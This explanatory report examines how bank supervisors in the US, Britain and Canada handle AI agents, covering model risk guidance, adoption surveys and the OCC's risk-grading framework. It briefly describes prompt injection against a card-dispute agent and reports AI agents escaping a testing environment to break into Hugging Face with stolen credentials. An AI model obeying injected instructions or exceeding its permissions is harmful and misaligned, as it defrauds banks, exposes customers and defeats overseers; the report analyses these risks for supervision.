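# How financial regulators are approaching the risks of AI agents in banking

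## How banks are supervised and what AI agents change

Banks in almost every country need a licence, and public authorities called supervisors can examine a bank from the inside and require it to change. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' financial soundness, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers and behave in markets. Banks are supervised more closely than almost any other industry because they hold the public's savings and the failure of one can bring down others.

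In 2025 and 2026, supervisors began to find AI agents in the banks they examine. These are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning and taking actions, such as using software, moving data or starting payments. The authorities have responded mostly with advice and with rules that predate agents. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that British banks were already testing agents in December 2025, when the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters that the regulator would apply its existing regimes. These include the one that holds senior managers responsible for wrongdoing. The FCA's own *The Mills Review*, a study of where AI is taking retail finance, advised against rushing to write new rules. Much therefore depends on which official texts a bank must obey and which it may set aside.

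### From statute to private finding

A bank's duty to investigate disputed payments illustrates the layers. When a customer in the United States reports a debit-card payment she did not make, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 requires her bank to investigate. Regulation E, the rule that fills in the details of the act, gives the bank ten business days, or longer if it credits the disputed money to the customer in the meantime. Both the statute and the rule are binding, so a bank that misses the deadline has broken the law, whatever software it was using.

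Guidance is an official text that sets out good practice but does not itself create a legal duty. In 2021 the US banking agencies adopted rules stating that guidance lacks the force of law and that examiners may not criticise a bank for "violating" it. The PRA similarly distinguishes its Rulebook, which is binding, from its supervisory statements, which describe what it expects.

In practice, the distinction between binding rules and guidance is less sharp. US law lets supervisors act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, but Congress never defined the phrase. In October 2025, the OCC and another federal banking regulator proposed defining it more narrowly. A bank learns from guidance what its supervisor considers sound. It may depart from that guidance but should expect to explain why.

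Banks explain their controls to supervisors during examinations. Examiners read board papers, interview staff and test whether the controls work as the bank claims. In the disputes department, they might pull a few hundred closed cases and check the dates, reasons and refunds against Regulation E. The largest banks have teams of examiners who do little else all year, so the process is closer to an ongoing conversation than an annual inspection. JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* reports that the Bank of England and the PRA have made AI a supervisory priority for 2026 and are also pursuing it through dialogue with firms.

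Examiners record most of the problems they find in private documents. In the United States, they issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that describes a weakness the bank's management must commit to fixing. Examiners later check whether it has been fixed. If the bank is too slow, the supervisor can issue a formal order, which is normally public and enforceable in court, and can then impose fines or limit the bank's business. British supervisors can also require a bank to obtain a report from an independent expert, usually at the bank's expense.

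Banks are not normally allowed to publish their supervisors' findings, so outsiders cannot count how often examiners have told a bank to restrict an AI agent. A year with no public orders about agents could mean that supervisors took no action or that they acted in private. Quite possibly, supervisors do more of their oversight in private than through published guidance.

### Which bodies can bind a bank

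Much of the public writing on AI in banking comes from international bodies that have no power over any bank.

| Body | What it does | Can it bind a bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Coordinates national financial authorities and the bodies that set global standards | No |
| Basel Committee | Brings central banks and supervisors together to set global standards for banks | Only once a country puts the standard into its own law |
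| G7 Cyber Expert Group | Advises G7 finance ministers and central bank governors on cybersecurity in finance | No |
| National supervisors, such as the OCC, the PRA and the FCA | Examine individual banks and require changes | Yes |
| European Central Bank | Supervises the largest banks in the euro area directly | Yes |

The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis, and it still reports to them. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned of a possible disorderly correction in markets and of the risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in his *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). In June the FSB had published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which recommends twelve practices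 for financial firms that adopt AI. The FSB offers them as a "menu", says it does not intend to set an international standard, and reminds firms that they must still comply with local law. The final version followed in October, with a call for firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

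The FSB's practices are a menu, but the law firm Skadden told its clients in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) that they pull together what major regulators already expect and are likely to influence how supervisors work. This is plausible because the officials who agree the FSB's texts come largely from the central banks and supervisory agencies that examine banks at home. A practice in those texts can lead an examiner to question a bank about it a year later, though the bank may have a good answer.

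The Basel Committee has a more established way of getting its standards into law. Its members agree on a standard, most famously on how much capital a bank must hold against losses, and each jurisdiction then writes its own version. The European Union put the Basel capital standards into a regulation that applies directly to its banks. US agencies write their own rules, which have differed from the EU's in content and timing. A Basel standard on AI would bind a bank only after the bank's jurisdiction had written it into its own rules.

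The G7 Cyber Expert Group has a narrower focus. It publishes principles and statements that are not binding on banks, and it gives officials a place to discuss cross-border attacks. JD Supra lists it among the forums through which the Bank of England and the PRA coordinate their work on AI.

### What makes a system an agent

Credit-scoring models and chatbots don't change anything in a bank's books by themselves. A credit-scoring model uses facts about an applicant to produce a score that may determine whether they get a loan, but only because people decided beforehand what should follow from each score. A chatbot answers questions, and its bad advice causes harm when someone acts on it.

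An agent uses tools, which are connections to other software that let it look up a record, send a letter or post a payment. Given a goal, it chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses the next tool, repeating this until the task is complete. The money may therefore have left the account before a person reads the record of the case.

The FSB's draft describes agents as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently. Many products sold as agents would not meet this description. The Banking Scene, an industry site, offers a more practical test, part of which is whether the system has some freedom to choose its tools. If the designers have fixed every step and tool in advance, the system is closer to ordinary automation.

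This difference changes what supervisors have to examine. An examiner can judge a scoring model largely by its accuracy, which can be tested by running the model on past applicants and comparing its predictions with what happened. Accuracy still matters for an agent, but the examiner also needs to know which systems it can enter, how large a payment it can make without approval, and whether the bank can reconstruct why it acted. An agent may also handle two identical cases differently, so a clean sample of its past work is weaker evidence of how it will behave in future than it would be for a scoring model. The OCC has drawn up a framework that its examiners can use to grade such risks. Rusu named "the ability for something to be done at pace" as a main source of new risk, since an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices the first.

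### How far banks had gone by late 2026

The most useful figures come from a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which appeared on 26 October 2026 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It covers insurers, investment firms and other financial companies as well as banks. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results:

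- 80% had deployed agents, and a further 14% planned to do so within a year.
- 80% used agents to support human decisions.
- 46% had agents that could carry out actions within preset rules.
- 22% had agents that could act but needed human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time.

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. The headline figure of 80% includes firms whose "agents" only advised people, which made up between 10% and 34% of respondents. The range is wide because one firm can run several kinds of agent, so the categories overlap. If no firm appeared in more than one of the last three groups, 70% of respondents would have had an agent that could act. If the groups overlapped completely, 46% would have.

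Respondents were also cautious in how they used agents, most commonly for office productivity and coding. Only 16% had agents that handled customer communications, or 34% including deployments planned for the coming year. Even with planned deployments, the share was at most 9% for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The two regulators presented the findings as evidence about the firms that took part, not a full picture of the sector.

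The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all financial firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. The most likely explanation is that the two surveys define "autonomy" differently. If the Alliance counts any agent that can act within preset rules, the comparable British figure is between 46% and 70%, and the surveys roughly agree.

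The most comprehensive worldwide survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and authorities between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Fintech News Switzerland. It found that 52% of financial firms were experimenting with agentic AI. Authorities were well behind, with 48% of the 130 that took part still exploring the use of AI in their own work or not engaging with it at all, according to Retail Banker International.

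The consultancy KPMG found in June 2026 that 51% of banks were piloting agents, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026). According to the same article, Goldman Sachs was developing agents with the AI company Anthropic for transaction accounting and client vetting, and Morgan Stanley planned to test assistants that would deal with clients around the clock. Noto (2026), in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*, reports that UBS said in October it had given employees more than 12,700 personal agents. The number of agents is a poor measure of risk, because a personal agent might be able to move money or might only summarise documents.

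Noto also covers an October survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries. Of these, 99% said their banks used AI in decisions, while 18% said they had working arrangements for governing it. Some 42% lacked a kill switch, which is a way to stop an AI system or limit what it is allowed to do. Microsoft and the software firm SAS paid for the survey, and both sell products for closing such gaps. The survey's questions were about AI in general, so the 99% figure does not measure the use of agents.

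*An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises treating claims that banks have adopted agentic AI skeptically, because the term has no clear definition. For example, Global Finance's *AI In Finance* presents Blue Buddy, a system at BBVA's bank in Peru, as agentic AI, but describes it as searching product manuals, regulations and procedures to answer questions, which is closer to a well-informed chatbot. According to Finadium's *Evident*, the research firm Evident concluded in December 2025 that banks were promising more from agents than they delivered, and that even banks using agentic tools, such as BNY and Capital One, kept people involved at every step.

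Agents were therefore common in finance by late 2026, but few had power over customers' money. Few banks yet run the kind of systems that most official texts on the subject cover, so supervisors have some time to prepare but little experience of what goes wrong.

### A card-dispute agent and four ways it can do harm

A hypothetical bank, further along than most in adopting AI agents, uses one to handle 20,000 card disputes a day. When a customer reports a payment she does not recognise, the agent reads her records, compares the payment with her past spending, and either refunds her or writes to refuse the claim. The bank rents the underlying model from an outside developer and sends each case to that developer's computers.

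The most obvious risk is that the agent makes mistakes. If it decides 20,000 cases a day and gets 1% wrong, a lower error rate than many human teams achieve, it still makes 200 wrong decisions a day. Some give money to people who are not owed it, and others deny refunds to customers who are legally entitled to them. If the errors follow a pattern, such as misreading foreign merchants' names, the same group of customers loses every time, and the overall error rate may hardly change.

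An attacker could also manipulate the agent by hiding instructions in the text it reads from strangers, including customers' messages and attached documents. This technique is known as prompt injection. If the agent follows the instructions, a fraudster might collect refunds on payments he made himself, or see other people's data, since the agent can open customer records. Noto reports that JPMorgan Chase has restricted outside agents' access to its systems over security concerns.

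The bank also depends on the agent's developer. If the developer's service goes down for three days, 60,000 disputes pile up while the legal deadlines keep running, and the bank may no longer employ enough people who know how to work through them by hand. The developer could also cause a less visible failure by updating the model, because the agent might then decide borderline cases differently even though nobody at the bank had changed anything.

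The remaining danger arises when agents at many banks act the same way at the same time. Suppose twenty banks rent the same model for the same job, and one morning all their agents mistake a large retailer's genuine charges for fraud. Each bank refunds its own customers, and the retailer faces repayment demands from all twenty at once. An examiner at any one of the banks might find a modest number of mistaken refunds and no sign that the other nineteen had made the same mistake. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, raised a similar concern about markets in November 2026. Agents that respond to similar information could amplify price swings and strains on liquidity, the ready cash that firms need to meet payments, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

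## Model risk rules and the US decision to leave agents out

Banks relied on fallible software long before AI agents, and supervisors developed a way to control it. Model risk management is the set of rules and routines a bank uses to test, approve and monitor its quantitative models. For fifteen years the main US text on it was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which also supervises many banks, wrote it with the OCC. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text that does not cover AI agents.

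### How model risk management works

SR 11-7 followed the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide in a crash, and too few independent people had questioned the results, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion article about the 2026 change.

Under the 2011 guidance, a model is a quantitative method that uses statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into estimates. A card-fraud model, for example, takes in the amount, time and place of a payment, estimates the probability that a thief made it, and sends a score to the disputes department. Some of the inputs can be expert judgement, but the output must be quantitative. A model can do harm if its estimates are wrong or if the bank misuses a sound model, for instance by applying one developed for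 debit cards to business accounts.

A bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), which is the 2011 text with technical changes, suggests recording each model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned checks. With a complete inventory, a bank can see when several of its models draw on the same faulty data.

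Before the bank uses a model, people who did not build it and have no stake in its approval should validate it. They start with the design, asking why the developers chose these variables, whether the data resemble the bank's customers, and what happens when the inputs change a little. A large jump in the score after a tiny change in the payment suggests an unstable model. They also compare the model's estimates with what later happened, a check called back-testing. If the fraud model gave 10,000 payments a 5% chance of being fraudulent, about 500 should have turned out to be fraud. If 900 did, the model is understating the risk. When validators find serious faults, the bank should keep the model out of use or tightly restrict it until the faults are fixed.

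The guidance calls its underlying principle "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises when the product launches has the wrong incentives, even if she is highly competent. A validator who reports to a manager with no standing in the bank may lack the influence to get the faults she finds corrected.

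Once a model is in use, staff keep checking that the data are accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also record each time an employee overrules the model. If employees overrule it often, or usually improve on it when they do, the model probably needs rebuilding. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year. The same principles applied to models bought from suppliers, although a bank that can't see a supplier's code has to rely more on testing how the product behaves.

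None of this was binding, but banks tended to treat it as close to obligatory because examiners used it to judge them. The American Banker article points out that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, which can reject them, and defines "rule" broadly enough to include many texts that create no duties. GAO's conclusion therefore concerned Congress's right to review the guidance and did not make it binding on banks.

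### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it to the banks it supervises as Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge but is looser than the earlier guidance on almost every point.

| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates from data | Only complex methods; simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules do not count |
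| Which banks it is for | All banks under the Federal Reserve and the OCC, in proportion to their use of models; under the FDIC, generally those with at least $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |
| Use before validation | When validation is not feasible, with other controls in place | Also when the business need is urgent, with other controls in place |
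| Harm it addresses | Financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |

The 2011 guidance singled out spreadsheets as especially prone to model risk, but the 2026 definition of a model excludes the simple arithmetic in them. The new guidance may still be relevant to a bank below $30 billion if its models are unusually numerous or complex.

In line with their 2021 rules on guidance, the agencies also wrote that failing to follow this guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they kept their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor control of models.

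Another footnote excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text, images or code, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks are to use their general risk management to decide what controls such systems need, and the guidance still applies to other kinds of AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the exclusion among the highlights in the body of the bulletin.

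At the hypothetical bank with the card-dispute agent, the guidance covers the statistical model that scores each payment for fraud, but not the agent that reads the score, decides the claim and posts the refund.

According to an OCC news release (2026), all three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request formally invites evidence and opinions. Twelve weeks after the release, on 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. In November, the OCC (2026) had already given its examiners a framework that included questions about agents and was intended mainly for the systems that the bulletin had left out.

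### Accurate estimates and authorised actions

The old guidance, issued in 2011, did not fit agents well either. Its definition of a model required a quantitative output, and an agent's output is a refund, a letter or a changed record. An examiner would have had to stretch that definition to cover agents. A bank could still argue that the language model inside an agent is a large statistical calculation, and the guidance called for a rigorous control process even for methods outside its definition.

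Regulators could have rewritten the definition. A harder problem is that validation tests whether an estimate is accurate, and an agent that passes can still take actions that are unauthorised, unbounded and irreversible.

Suppose the dispute agent refunds $400 to a customer who was defrauded. Back-testing, which compares estimates with outcomes, would count this correct decision as a success. But if the bank had told the agent to pass anything above $250 to a person, the agent exceeded its authority, and the next payment it makes on that basis may go to a fraudster. Validators would find the problem only if they compared the agent's actions with its permissions, which back-testing does not do.

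Limits determine how much a mistake can cost. At 20,000 disputes a day, an agent that cannot refund more than $500 per case can pay out at most $10 million a day, even if every decision is wrong. If 1% of its decisions are wrong, it can lose at most $100,000 a day on the 200 mistaken refunds. Without the cap, a single mistaken refund could be as large as the bank's systems allow, however rarely the agent makes mistakes.

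Banks can undo some actions more easily than others. Under Regulation E, a bank that credits a customer while it investigates may take the money back if it finds no error, provided it tells her. An instant payment to an account at another bank is much harder to recover. After a wrongful refusal, the bank can still pay later, but by then the customer may have missed her rent. That harm falls on her rather than the bank, so it fits poorly within the 2026 definition of model risk, which refers to financial consequences and mostly concerns banks' own losses.

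Even ordinary accuracy is hard to measure for an agent. An agent may treat identical cases differently, as the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, also notes in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*. Validators would therefore need to run each test case many times and study the spread of results. Back-testing also requires the bank to eventually learn which decisions were correct. If an agent refuses a valid claim and the customer gives up, the bank's records show a closed case and no error.

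Much of the existing model risk routine would still work for agents. A bank can keep an inventory of agents as easily as one of models, and add each agent's tools and permissions to the entry. Independent reviewers can challenge the decision to let an agent move money. If staff reverse an agent's decisions more and more often, that is as much a warning as it was for a scoring model. The bank would have to add tests for permissions, limits and recovery, which are closer to the controls it already applies to employees who can make payments.

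### The dispute over the exclusion

The agencies said they left agents out because the technology is changing quickly. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, but detailed advice on testing agents written in April 2026 might have gone out of date within months. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, took the exclusion as a sign that regulators considered definitive guidance impractical, and argued that banks must face the risks anyway. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell likewise told clients that the excluded systems are still subject to the general expectations for bank risk management.

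Keeping the old text also had drawbacks. The American Banker article criticizes the agencies but accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to large language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation.

The article criticizes the agencies for removing a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who has the power to challenge them, and the bank must now guess what answer will satisfy the examiners. Industry groups had asked for guidance before the change. In a submission to the White House, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) argued that the principles of the model risk guidance should apply to banks' adoption of AI, and wanted regulators to clarify how. In March 2026, the American Bankers Association and the Bank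 Policy Institute called for voluntary guidance on agents, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). The following month, the agencies cut back the existing guidance and issued none on agents.

The article is less convincing when it describes SR 11-7 as a framework for individual models, unsuited to networks in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. SR 11-7 told banks in 2011 to consider how their models interact and whether they share assumptions or data, and the 2026 guidance repeats this. The exclusion of agents is therefore harder to defend, because this part of the guidance suits them rather well.

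The speed of change in AI is a convincing reason to leave out test methods, which may need to change with each generation of models, but a much less convincing reason to leave out limits on what an agent may do. A cap on refunds works the same way whichever model the agent uses, as does a record of who approved its access to customers' accounts. The agencies could have written brief guidance on such controls in April without predicting how the technology would develop.

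Others have filled part of the gap. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that federal guidance had stopped short of rules but that examiners already had tools they could use. In September, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them small, so the playbook is relevant to many banks below the $30 billion mark. GAO has recommended that the federal regulator of credit unions widen its model risk guidance to cover more kinds of models, whereas the three banking agencies narrowed their definition of a model.

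Twenty-six attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, took their concerns about agents to Congress on 24 September. They wrote to the leaders of both parties asking for immediate regulation of AI development. They warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026), which lists 24 states despite its headline. They wanted federal oversight of safety testing and government-led responses to incidents, with public findings, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They also insisted that a federal law should not override state AI rules and should let state attorneys general enforce it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General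 Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

The attorneys general's main example was a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the Illinois office, OpenAI admitted within a week that its own agents were responsible. The agents had escaped a testing environment and broken in with stolen credentials. The attorneys general blamed a training method that rewards models for reaching a goal and so encourages them to reach it recklessly. If they are right, the incident shows the limits of accuracy testing, because an agent can get better at its task while taking more unauthorised actions.

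*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasted the attorneys general's appeal with a year in which the banking agencies put agentic AI outside their guidance. The two point in opposite directions, but they concern different companies, because the attorneys general directed their demands at AI developers. Such a law might change how OpenAI tests an agent before release, but it would not settle how much money a bank may let that agent move.

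### Britain and Canada

Supervisors elsewhere have kept AI inside their model risk guidance. CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. The scope of the British and Canadian guidance depends heavily on how it defines a model.

In Britain, the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since 17 May 2024. It covers banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models, mostly the larger ones. Like the PRA's other supervisory statements, it is not binding. The PRA borrowed most of the 2011 American definition of a model but allowed output to be qualitative as well as quantitative, so a decision to refuse a claim, or the letter explaining it, can count as output. The PRA also asks firms to consider similar controls for important rule-based systems that fall outside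 the definition, which the US agencies now leave out.

SS1/23 dates from 2023 and was not written with agents in mind, but its definition of a model does not exclude them. The language model that drives the dispute agent would very probably count as a model at a bank within scope. It is less clear whether the tools and permissions around it would count, because the statement's principles deal mainly with how a firm classifies, develops, validates and governs its models. A British bank could validate the language model thoroughly and still have given little thought to the size of payment the agent can make.

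Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Although E-23 is guidance, OSFI expects the institutions it supervises to follow it. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the Canadian branches of foreign banks, with controls in proportion to the risk. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, and does not require the output to be a number. OSFI also lists autonomy among the factors an institution should consider when it rates a model's risk.

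E-23 therefore comes closest to addressing the autonomy of agents, since a system that acts alone should receive a higher rating than one that gives the same answer to a human clerk. If none of the texts change, a dispute agent that a bank runs in New York, London and Toronto in the summer of 2027 would fall outside the US model risk guidance but probably be covered by its British and Canadian equivalents. The bank may well apply the stricter treatment everywhere, because maintaining separate controls for one system is expensive, but a bank that operates only in the United States would not have that reason to do so.

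## How examiners grade the risk of an agent

In April 2026 the US agencies left AI agents out of their model risk guidance, and for six months examiners had no official text on how to judge agents. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin issued on 4 November, gave the OCC's own examiners a framework for examining how banks use AI in everyday business such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. A large bank may run thousands of agents, far more than examiners can study closely, so the most useful part of the framework may be its method for deciding which ones are risky.

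### A text for examiners that does not bind banks

"Super Intelligence" in the title means AI. An executive order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to use that term, or "SI". The OCC explains in a footnote that it covers everything the law already defined as artificial intelligence, along with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so it can include a program that sorts a bank's emails. The OCC discloses in another footnote that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

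The framework has even less force than guidance. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework contains no enforceable standards, and its wording is permissive. For example, a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences grow, and a bank "may" write down what an agent is for.

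A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework. Examiners cannot criticise a bank for departing from guidance, but the OCC's rule, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, lets them cite guidance, even in writing, as an example of safe and sound conduct. An examiner could therefore write that it was unsound for a bank's agent to be able to make unauthorised payments, but not that the bank had failed to follow the framework.

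The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks already sort risks into types, each with its own managers and limits, such as credit risk (borrowers may not repay), operational risk (people or systems may fail) and compliance risk (the bank may break the law). The bank has a compliance problem if the card-dispute agent refuses a valid claim, and an operational loss if it pays the same refund twice. This arrangement leaves each problem with people who already know how to handle it, whereas a separate AI department might understand the software well but know little about Regulation E.

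The drawback is that the OCC explicitly does not require banks to aggregate AI risk. Suppose a bank has fifty agents, each graded low-risk, all running on the same model. If an update makes the model more error-prone, all fifty get worse on the same day, which a bank looking at the grades one by one would not have foreseen. Banks also don't have to set a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning the amount of risk the board is willing to take. However, the framework's governance component mentions that a board may set one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A large bank with many agents would probably benefit from doing so.

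### Six pillars and sixteen components

The OCC divides the examiner's work into sixteen components and groups them under six pillars. Two components, human control and cybersecurity, each belong to two pillars. The right-hand column gives examples of questions an examiner could ask about the card-dispute agent.

| Pillar | Components | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can the agent close an account, or only decide disputes? |
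| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to customers if it refuses valid claims? |
| Control | Human control (a person approves or watches what the agent does); cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management | What stops it from paying more than its limit? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human control; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for it? |
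| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Who handles disputes while it is switched off? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Can the bank show that the limit worked last month? |

The purpose component is important because it gives the examiner something to compare the agent's behaviour with. Before a bank deploys an agent, and again after any material change, it may record what the agent is and is not designed to do, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. For the dispute agent, this record might fill two pages. The examiner can see that a $600 refund exceeded the agent's authority only if somebody wrote down the $500 limit.

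Other components bring back parts of the model risk guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, some of its principles "may be instructive" for agents, with the checks adapted to systems that behave differently from run to run and that suppliers continuously update. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. An agent's permissions may count as part of its attack surface, which is all the points at which an attacker could get in.

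The resilience component also covers agents that the bank does not own. For example, a customer's personal AI assistant might file a dispute on her behalf, which the bank's own agent could then decide.

### Why a simple agent can be riskier than a sophisticated model

Under the OCC's overarching principle, a risk grade may depend on the potential consequences of failure or misuse, how far the bank has handed decisions and actions over to the system (transfer of agency), and the degree of human oversight. The grade does not depend on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

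A short script that pays every invoice below $10,000 could pay a thousand false ones overnight, while the best language model on the market could not do that if it can only write a memo that somebody then reads.

When a bank grades a particular use, the factors it may consider include:

- the consequence of the decision, and the effect on customers and on the bank's finances
- whether the bank can reverse the action
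- the system's autonomy and the scope of its permissions
- how sensitive its data are
- whether the bank can explain its output
- its provenance, meaning where the model and its data came from
- which other systems depend on it, or it on them.

The framework ends with a method for sorting uses into risk tiers and a definition of each tier. The OCC labels both "illustrative", so a bank may keep its own tiers.

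Human oversight is hard to grade because it lowers an agent's risk, and that risk also determines how much oversight the agent gets. Suppose a bank puts its dispute agent in a low risk tier because a clerk approves every refund. Systems in low tiers need less oversight, so the bank moves the clerk to other work. The agent now pays refunds on its own but keeps the low grade it received because of the clerk. For other risks, banks avoid this problem by grading each risk twice, once as if there were no controls and once with the controls in place. Doing the same for agents would show how much a low grade depended on human oversight.

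Sophistication also matters more than the principle implies. The OCC's reasoning works for a system that stays within its permissions, but a very capable agent might not. The official permissions of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July would have been a poor guide to what they could do. If two agents have identical permissions, the more capable one could be more dangerous because it is better at finding ways around them. Examiners should probably test the limits on a more sophisticated agent more rigorously, even if its sophistication doesn't change its tier.

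### Grading the dispute agent and a drafting assistant

The hypothetical bank also has a drafting assistant, which helps employees write internal memos. It runs on the same model as the dispute agent but cannot open customer records or send anything.

| Factor | Card-dispute agent | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a mistake | A customer loses money the law entitles her to, or the bank pays an invalid claim | A colleague receives a poor memo |
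| Reversibility | The bank can often take back a refund, but a late payment may not repair the harm of a refusal | An employee can correct the draft |
| Autonomy | Decides and pays without approval | Writes when an employee asks |
| Permissions | Customer records, refunds and letters | The document on the screen |
| Data | Names, accounts and spending | Internal business documents |
| Volume | 20,000 cases a day | A few drafts per employee |

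An examiner would very probably put the agent in a high risk tier and the assistant in a low one. Both use the same model, so the difference in tier comes entirely from what the bank lets each system do.

Taking away the agent's power to act would lower its risk grade the most. If it only recommended a decision and a trained clerk made it, the bank would have transferred much less agency. The agent would still rank as riskier than the assistant, because customers' legal rights would depend partly on its recommendations and a busy clerk might accept most of them without much thought.

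A lower cap on refunds protects only the bank, not its customers. Cutting the cap from $500 to $25 reduces the most that the agent could pay out in a day from $10 million to $500,000, but it does not help a customer whose valid $2,000 claim the agent refuses.

The bank could instead let the agent grant small refunds and send every claim it would refuse to a person. Each unsupervised mistake would then cost the bank at most $25, and only a person could refuse a claim. The reviews would be expensive. If the agent would have refused 30% of claims, staff would have to review 6,000 a day, on top of the claims above the cap. A bank that pays for those reviews has a good argument for a lower tier.

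The agent's risk grade should rise if the bank lets it send instant payments to accounts at other banks, which are hard to recover, or close the accounts of customers it suspects of lying.

The assistant's risk grade can rise too. Someone might connect it to the email system so that it can send what it writes, or give it access to customer files. A department might start using it for letters that refuse refunds, and employees might stop reading the letters before they go out. None of these changes requires a better model, and an employee could make some of them in an afternoon without telling anyone senior. Replacing the model with a much more powerful one would barely change the grade. A bank that reassesses its systems only when it buys new software would miss most of the changes that affect the grade.

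### Singapore's guidelines and their three measures

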